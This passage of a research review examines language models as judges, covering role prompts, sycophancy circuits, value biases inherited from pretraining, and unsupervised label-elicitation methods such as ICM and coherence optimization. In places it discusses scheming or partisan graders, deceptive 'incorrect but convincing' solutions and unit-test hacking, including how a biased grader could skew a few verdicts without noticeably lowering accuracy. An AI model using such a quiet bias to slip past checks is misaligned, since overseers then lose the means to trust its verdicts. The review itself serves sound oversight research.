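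Researchers also often give pretrained and post-trained judges different prompts. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) gave worked examples only to the pretrained judges. When it gave them to the post-trained judges too, the results changed little. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct preferred its own responses to the base model's 82.0% of the time without examples and 78.0% with them. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) also shows base models examples, in this case to predict how well they will perform after post-training. It gives models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters two solved comparisons, then tests whether they assign a higher probability to the better of two new answers.

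### Why results from post-trained judges may not carry over

The instruction "You are a strict reviewer" could change a base model's verdicts less than an assistant's, because developers train assistants, but not base models, to follow system prompts. It could also change them more, because a base model has no default character to keep its verdicts consistent.

Post-training can also change how strongly a model responds to other text in the prompt. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined this in Llama-3.1-8B by stating a false answer before the model replied. Some attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one place in the text to another, carried the stated opinion towards the reply, and others retrieved the model's own answer. Both kinds were already present in the base model. Post-training left the retrieval heads almost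 unchanged, but the ten strongest early opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116 in the post-trained model, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

So a post-trained judge may defer to a colleague's opinion more readily than its base model would, and a role prompt that corrects this in an assistant may have less to correct in a base model. The result concerns the components of one small model and does not measure how often either version would change a verdict.

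A researcher could adapt the test proposed for the Waluigi effect by giving both versions of an open-weight model the same role prompts and recording false passes and false fails separately.

### Values that come from the base model

A role prompt may also leave a preference from pretraining unchanged. The best evidence for such preferences comes from reward models. Developers usually make a reward model by training a language model on human choices between pairs of responses, so that it can score new ones. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the original model's preferences survive this training.

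The researchers ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This produces a complete ranking, so nobody has to choose which answers to test. In earlier work with this method, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

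Christian and colleagues then studied ten leading reward models with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To save computation, they scored only words from lists that psychologists had compiled. One list contains words for agency (achieving one's own goals), such as "success" and "skills", and another has words for communion (relationships with other people), such as "love" and "friends".

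When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The difference was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama-based models and 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

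### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Christian and colleagues often use "base model" for whatever model a reward model was built on, usually a post-trained one. But they also tested base models in the strict sense, the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which had no reward training or other post-training. They ranked 82 nouns by the probability that each model gave them as the answer. The same pattern appeared in both the pretrained and post-trained versions, with agency words ranked higher in Llama and communion words higher in Gemma.

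They also compared the post-trained models over their whole shared vocabulary. The obvious measure is the difference in a token's log-probability between two models, but this can be large for a token that neither would ever produce. They therefore multiplied it by the token's average probability:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here p is one model's probability and q is the other's. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.6, the log-probabilities differ by 1.1 and the score is 0.44. If p is one in a billion and q is one in a million, the log-probabilities differ by 6.9 but the score is only about 0.000003. With Gemma as p and Llama as q, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token for the question about the greatest thing, and "Love" had the second lowest, after a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 tested pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged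 from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

To test whether reward training removes the difference, they trained their own reward models from the post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed in the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With a different dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preferences. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did, and 100,000 preferences did not close its gap with either of the others.

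### What an inherited lean means for a named role

These experiments used one-word answers to questions about values, not verdicts on another model's output. Their results are unlikely to matter when a judge checks whether 347 × 28 = 9,616. They matter more when the prompt asks which of two responses is better and no fact settles the question, such as when one advises a user to take a job abroad and the other advises staying near family. A judge built on Llama might favour the first and a judge built on Gemma the second, even if both prompts describe the same impartial reviewer.

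Christian and colleagues did not vary the role, so a role prompt might remove the lean. In the mixture formula, the two base models may weight speakers differently. Llama might give more weight to speakers who value independence, in which case a prompt that describes a different speaker could change the answer. But if most of the characters a model imitates share the lean, replacing one reviewer with another will not remove it.

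A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by testing base models from both families in several roles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Llama judge passes 60% of responses that recommend independence and the Gemma judge passes 45%. If a strict role lowers these figures to 40% and 25%, it has made both judges less lenient without changing the 15-point gap between them. If an impartial role brings both to about 50%, the lean probably came from the speaker each model assumed by default.

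Comparing base models from different developers could help detect hidden aims as well as biases, but it reveals a bias only if the models lean in different directions. Reward models built on Gemma and Qwen both favoured communion, so agreement between judges from those two families would be weak evidence that either is neutral on questions involving communion.

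## Whether examples draw out a truthful grader

A researcher can show a base model several answers with verdicts, then one with the verdict left blank, instead of naming the grader's role. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and they call a prompt without examples zero-shot.

Base models often judge badly without examples. Even with Wen and colleagues' optimised prompt, base Llama 3 models correctly judged 48% of solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), picked the more helpful and harmless of two responses 50% of the time (Alpaca), and were right 60% of the time on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Guessing would be right about half the time.

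Part of the problem was a stray space at the end of the original prompts, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* in January 2026. Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word, so in the training text a separate space token mostly comes before a number. The model continued "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but when the prompt ended in a space, it continued with a distance from Spain. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and improved accuracy with randomly labelled examples more.

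### What a graded example adds

A graded example is more direct evidence of how the grader judges than a description of the grader, because it includes a verdict. It also shows what question to answer and which words to answer with. After several examples that end in True or False, a base model is much less likely to write anything else.

The mixture formula gives the effect of labeled examples on the choice of grader. If a careful grader labels 95% of answers correctly and a careless one 60%, each correct label in the prompt multiplies the careful grader's odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. Eight correct labels multiply them by about 40. But if four of the eight labels are wrong, the careful grader's odds end up about 650 times lower than they were before the examples, so examples with random labels should make the verdicts worse.

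Randomly labelled examples often improved accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues gave base Llama 3.1 models examples with half the labels True and half False, assigned at random. Four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on the maths solutions and 13 points on the misconceptions. On the helpfulness comparisons, a single randomly labelled example brought accuracy to within 1 point of the accuracy with correctly labelled examples.

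Much of the benefit of examples therefore seems to come from showing the task and its format, not from selecting a more careful grader. Correct labels still helped in maths, where accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with correct ones. Those 7 points could come from a better grader persona or from a clearer idea of what "True" means in the prompt. On one other task, guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, examples with random labels led to significantly worse verdicts than no examples at all.

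### Internal Coherence Maximization

Researchers have no correct labels for answers that nobody can check. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a search method from Wen and colleagues, gets labels from the base model itself. It searches for labels that are easy to predict from one another and don't contradict each other.

The first part of the score is mutual predictability. For each answer x_i with label y_i, ICM puts all the other answers and their labels into the prompt as examples and reads the log-probability that the model gives to y_i. It then adds up the results:

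$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

D is the whole labelled set, and D ∖ (x_i, y_i) is the set without the item being predicted. P(D) is negative or zero, and close to zero when the labels follow a pattern the model recognises.

Calling every answer True is such a pattern, so the second part of the score, I(D), counts contradictions. For maths, two different answers to the same problem cannot both be True. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be True. The full score is

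$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

where α sets the importance of predictability relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30.

Four claims illustrate the score. One is that honesty is more harmless than lying, and another is the reverse. The other two compare writing correct code with hacking unit tests, which means making a program pass its checks without doing its job. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

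| Claims labelled True | Probability of each label, given the other three | P | I | U with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Lying and hacking are more harmless | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| Honesty and hacking are more harmless | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| All four claims | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The top two rows are equally consistent because one is the exact reverse of the other, so contrast-consistent search (CCS) gives them the same loss. ICM can distinguish them because the base model has learned what "harmless" means and predicts that label for both honesty and correct code.

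The last row has the best score, although it contains two contradictions (the sum counts each twice, once in each order). Wen and colleagues also found that maximising U left many contradictions in practice, so ICM repairs contradictions directly as well. Among the consistent rows, the top one has the best score.

The search has five steps:

1. Label a few answers at random (eight often worked well) and repair any contradictions.
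2. Pick another answer. It may already have a label, which lets the search correct early mistakes.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more probable, with the current labelled set as examples.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two answers and keep the pair with the highest U.
5. Keep the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and gradually decreases.

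Accepting some bad changes early helps the search leave a poor set of labels. In preliminary tests, the model performed close to chance when the search started with no labels, and the search often got stuck when it started with random labels or zero-shot verdicts on every answer. Starting with only wrong labels moderately reduced the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on TruthfulQA.

A researcher can then use the labels as examples in a prompt or fine-tune the model on them. The labels come from a base model in both cases, but the judge remains a base model in the strict sense only with prompting.

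### How accurate the judges were

The table gives the accuracy of judges built from Llama base models, with 8 billion parameters for maths and 70 billion for the other two tasks. The last three rows come from fine-tuning.

| Method | Maths solutions | Misconceptions | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 48% | 60% | 50% |
| CCS probe | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| Labels from GPT-4o, a post-trained model | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
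| Labels from ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| Benchmark labels (for helpfulness, one person's ratings) | 78.1% | 92.0% | 65.5% |

ICM's labels worked about as well as the correct ones on maths and misconceptions. On helpfulness they worked better than individual people's ratings, but accuracy there meant agreeing with the majority of four human raters. A judge could therefore score well by predicting a typical rater's answer, without being an honest grader.

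Guessing an author's gender tested whether ICM could exceed human skill. Each item paired a blog post by a man with one by a woman. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time, and ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on correct labels. However, Shrivastava and colleagues later measured zero-shot accuracy of about 75% on this task, about 10 points higher than in the original experiment. If that is right, the base model was already well ahead of people before any search.

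To test whether base models simply tolerate wrong labels, Wen and colleagues corrupted correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as ICM's. The ICM labels always produced better judges, perhaps because they matched the model's own understanding of the task. But ICM's remaining mistakes may also match that understanding, in which case the model's predictions would not expose them.

RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The ICM reward model built on the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.79 on average, but one trained on the same number of human labels did better. The gap was clearest on difficult chats and one set of maths questions, where most of the reward models were close to guessing and the human-labelled one scored 0.66. In an earlier version of the work, which Anthropic published in June 2025 and which used the weaker Claude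 3.5 Haiku, the ICM reward model beat its human-labelled counterpart, and the resulting assistant won 60% of comparisons with the human-trained one.

Wen and colleagues expect ICM to overtake human labels once models are far better than people at the task. The comparison between Haiku and Sonnet doesn't support this yet, because the stronger model gained more from human labels.

They also designed a task that ICM should fail. For each pair of poems, the correct choice was the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt only asked which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. ICM's search can bring out a concept the model already connects with the question, but it cannot discover a preference known only to the people who set the task.

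### Simpler methods and failed reproductions

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code and settings that the original team confirmed, the accuracy of the helpfulness labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On the gender task, accuracy rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Without correct labels, a researcher could not have known when to stop the search.

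They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA unintentionally revealed information about the correct labels. The rule required all answers to a question that shared a correct label to receive the same predicted label. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are among the wrong answers to a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government. They can't all be right, so requiring the search to give them the same label strongly hints that they are all wrong. This may have inflated the 90.9% in the table.

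Bootstrapping, which takes far fewer resources, did nearly as well as correct labels in their tests. It uses some of the model's zero-shot verdicts as examples for a new round of verdicts, which then serve as examples themselves. Combined with consistency rules, it closed between 83% and 100% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct labels.

This success was limited to small training sets. When the team increased the training items from about 2,000 to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained around 10 points. The unsupervised methods gained less or nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that the larger set probably taught the model something new, and that labels drawn from the model itself cannot do this.

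### Whether coherent labels have to be true

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why such methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of labels as the log-probability that the model gives to the whole set when it receives the items one at a time:

$$\chi = \sum_{n} \log_2 P\big(y_n \mid x_n,\, (x_1,y_1), \dots, (x_{n-1},y_{n-1})\big)$$

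Without its minus sign, this is the number of bits needed to record the labels for someone who has the same model. Labels that follow a familiar pattern need few bits. In theory the order of the items doesn't matter, though for real language models this is only approximately true.

In an example from the paper, mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on chips. But 30% of people use mayonnaise on both, while only 17.5% combine mustard with ketchup. The most coherent pair of answers is therefore mayonnaise twice, even though mayonnaise is not the most popular answer to either question. Similarly, a model that judges by coherence can reject a verdict that looks likely in isolation if it fits badly with the others.

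ICM's score differs from coherence in that it predicts each label from all the others, not only the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues mention a related philosophical debate about reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they agree. Some philosophers worry that mutually supporting beliefs are circular.

This difference matters if the model might be imitating a partisan. Suppose an honest grader has a weight of 0.9 and a partisan has a weight of 0.1, they disagree about five answers, and each gives their preferred label 95% of the time. The table compares, in bits, two ways of labelling the five answers.

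| Score | All five labels honest | All five labels partisan |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual predictability (ICM) | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Coherence | −0.52 | −3.69 |

Mutual predictability is nearly the same for honest and partisan labels. Given four partisan labels, the model assigns almost all its probability to a partisan grader, so it easily predicts the fifth. Mutual predictability ignores how unlikely such a grader was to begin with. Coherence counts that low initial probability, but only once, so the honest labels keep an advantage of about 3.2 bits however many labels there are.

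Checking for contradictions may not help draw out a truthful grader, because a partisan who marks System A's answer True and every conflicting answer False never labels two incompatible answers True.

ICM's search gives the honest grader some protection. For the first of the five answers, the model gives the honest label a probability of 0.86, and adding that label to the set makes the next honest label more likely. But if the partisan started with more than half the weight, the same process would settle on his labels and turn a probable bias into a nearly certain one.

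Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability solves the problem found by Farquhar and colleagues, whose probes often detected a character's opinion instead of the truth. Mutual predictability excludes many arbitrary patterns that satisfy CCS, but it does not necessarily exclude a character's opinion.

Qiu and colleagues respond to the broader worry that a search for coherence could end in a conspiracy theory. They argue that a pretrained model has already learned so many facts that most false belief systems fit badly with what it predicts. They leave open whether this is enough to single out one best set of beliefs. Their argument works well against a flat-earther, who has to contradict much of physics, but less well against a partisan who accepts every fact and misjudges only a few answers, because biased reviews of that sort are common in pretraining data.

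Qiu and colleagues' main theorem has a similar limit. It covers methods that learn from some labelled data and penalise answers that take many bits to describe. The method with the highest guaranteed minimum accuracy measures bits with the model closest to the process that generated the data, in practice a pretrained model. Qiu and colleagues stress that the best guarantee need not give the best results in ordinary cases. They offer only a conjecture, with a heuristic argument, about when maximising coherence alone would achieve the same thing. The theorem also defines accuracy as agreement with the process that generated the data. If that process is people writing text, answers that repeat popular errors can count as accurate.

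In the paper's most encouraging experiment, on deception, GPT-5, a post-trained model, wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, and others meant to be "incorrect but convincing". A tiny judge, Qwen3-0.6B (the name could refer to either the base or the post-trained version), gave higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it read them separately. The researchers then measured how much more probable the solutions in a group became when the judge read them together, and the honest solutions scored higher.

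Qiu and colleagues infer that an adversary could stay plausible across many related contexts only by being truthful. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the deceptive solutions were written on request and every solution in a deceptive group was meant to be wrong. A partisan who gave one false verdict among many honest ones would leave far fewer inconsistencies to detect.

They also compared base and post-trained Qwen3 models as measures of coherence. With larger models, coherence as measured by the base models came to agree best with the ratings of eight AI systems on LMArena, a site where people vote for the response they prefer. This favours base models, but such votes are a poor measure of truth.

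### Stress tests on base Llama models

ICM and bootstrapping looked good on datasets that were unusually favourable. Correct and incorrect items were about equally common, every item had a definite answer, and no other feature of the text was more noticeable than correctness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* removed these conditions one at a time, using the Llama 3.1 8B and 70B base models.

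The team tested prompts with no examples, random examples and bootstrapped examples. They used bootstrapping instead of the full ICM search because it takes much less computation and gives labels of similar accuracy. They also tested unsupervised probes (CCS and principal component analysis, or PCA) and a probe trained on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They used the correct labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true", which would be impossible for answers that nobody can check.

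In the first test, the judge had to pick the correct one of two maths solutions after reading "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from one of them at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, accuracy changed by less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and by less than 2 when one was in a different tense. The paper suggests that the professor's opinion was the most salient of the three features. The Alice experiments examined only probes, but this test also measured verdicts the base model gave when prompted.

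The second test used statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, the verdicts mostly tracked political leaning, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the verdicts from every method except the ensembles of PCA probes still tracked political leaning more closely than truth. Political claims are hard to check from memory, so a lack of knowledge may have contributed. But an honest grader who didn't know would give scores close to 0.5, whatever the statement's political leaning.

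Comments from a news site produced a similar result. The question was whether each comment was sexually explicit, but every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked whether it was toxic about as closely or more closely. In both datasets, the wording of the question often failed to determine what the judge measured. A habit of answering according to the most noticeable feature explains both the toxicity results and the political verdicts, so the political verdicts don't necessarily reflect a partisan persona.

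### Rare offences and questions without answers

A judge that looks for misconduct will mostly see good conduct, so the researchers also varied the balance of the training data. On maths solutions, CCS and PCA probes did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct. Surprisingly, they did at least as well as on balanced data when every solution was wrong.

A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands written mostly by GPT-4o mini. Some were ordinary attempts at a task, and others also downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. The score is the chance that the judge ranks a safe sequence above a malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5.

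When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on easy statements scored above 0.75. Its training data did not include the command sequences, so their balance could not affect it. It scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. CCS could reach 0.75 with the smaller model when the data were balanced. Performance was low even on balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues attribute partly to features such as answer length.

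Even these scores may be too favourable. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones. A method could have used the resulting difference in style to separate the two groups without detecting anything dangerous.

The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good judge would be confident about the maths and give the opinions intermediate scores. The researchers measured this as

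$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

where G is the set of scores for maths solutions and X is an equal mixture of scores for maths and opinions. If both kinds of item have the same spread and average, the result is 50%. If the opinions all get scores close to the average maths score, it approaches 100%.

Some methods ranked a correct maths solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time. Yet no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%, so the judges were roughly as confident about opinions as about maths. Bootstrapped prompting ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers correct. Feeding verdicts back as examples could produce this result from a small initial bias towards liberal answers, just as ICM could settle on a partisan persona that starts with more than half the weight.

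### Ensembles and easy labelled tasks

The researchers tried two remedies. One was an ensemble, which combines the scores of 128 or 256 probes in the hope that at least some of them detect truth. In one version, they added a new probe unchanged if it agreed with the existing ensemble on more than half of the examples, and reversed its sign otherwise. An ensemble can cancel out scattered errors, but if most of its probes detect political leaning, the combined score will too.

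The other remedy was to add easy tasks with known answers. The researchers either trained a probe on both the CCS loss and easy labelled statements, or weighted each probe in an ensemble according to how well it did on the easy statements. The unlabelled data would supply features that matter for the hard task, and the easy labels would rule out features unrelated to truth.

Both remedies helped in some tests, but neither was reliable. According to Canavan and colleagues, the PCA ensemble avoided political leaning on the PolitiFact statements but did not solve the toxicity problem. Knowing which of two numbers is larger is probably too little help in judging whether a comment is sexually explicit.

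Easy labelled tasks closer to the hard one might work better. A commenter on the post by Shrivastava and colleagues warned that training on easy cases doesn't work very well in practice if the hard cases are different enough. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the same difficulty for AI agents that do research, arguing that training on easy tasks removes the need to check hard ones only if developers can predict how the training will carry over. The paper adds that models' progress at writing is poor evidence that training will carry over to hard tasks, because people can judge writing and so give reliable feedback on it.

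### Accuracy and hidden aims

None of these experiments gave the grader a stake in the result. The paper by Canavan and colleagues explicitly excludes scheming AIs that might deliberately interfere with elicitation. The test with the professor's opinion checked whether other people can sway a judge, not whether the judge itself favors passing a particular answer.

A highly accurate grader can also have a dangerous bias. ICM scored 90.9% on 1,000 TruthfulQA test items, with a reported variation of 0.6 points. A partisan grader that deliberately passed five wrong answers it would otherwise have failed would lower that score by 0.5 points, which is too little to notice.

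Correct examples help against a partisan grader only if they bear on what he favours. Suppose an example correctly labels a mistake by his favourite system as a mistake. If he would give that label 10% of the time and an honest grader would give it 95% of the time, the example multiplies the odds of the honest grader over the partisan one by 9.5. A researcher should therefore include known mistakes by each system she intends to judge. She still has to guess what the partisan might favour, and she needs to know the correct labels herself, because a partisan model would supply biased ones.

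Unusual aims may be less of a problem when a search produces the labels. The sun poems suggest that ICM will not settle on an unusual preference unless the model already connects it with the question. Familiar biases are more worrying, because political leaning and deference to a professor influenced base models' verdicts even when the prompt did not ask for them.

A researcher could test whether ICM corrects a partisan grader's labels by starting it on a base model with accurate labels, except that every wrong answer from System A is marked correct. If the finished labels still favour System A, she could swap the systems' names and run the search again to see whether the bias follows the names or the writing style. ICM's recovery from entirely wrong starting labels on TruthfulQA gives some reason to hope it would correct the bias, but those labels conflicted with the model's idea of truth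 on every question, while a partisan's would conflict with it on only a few.
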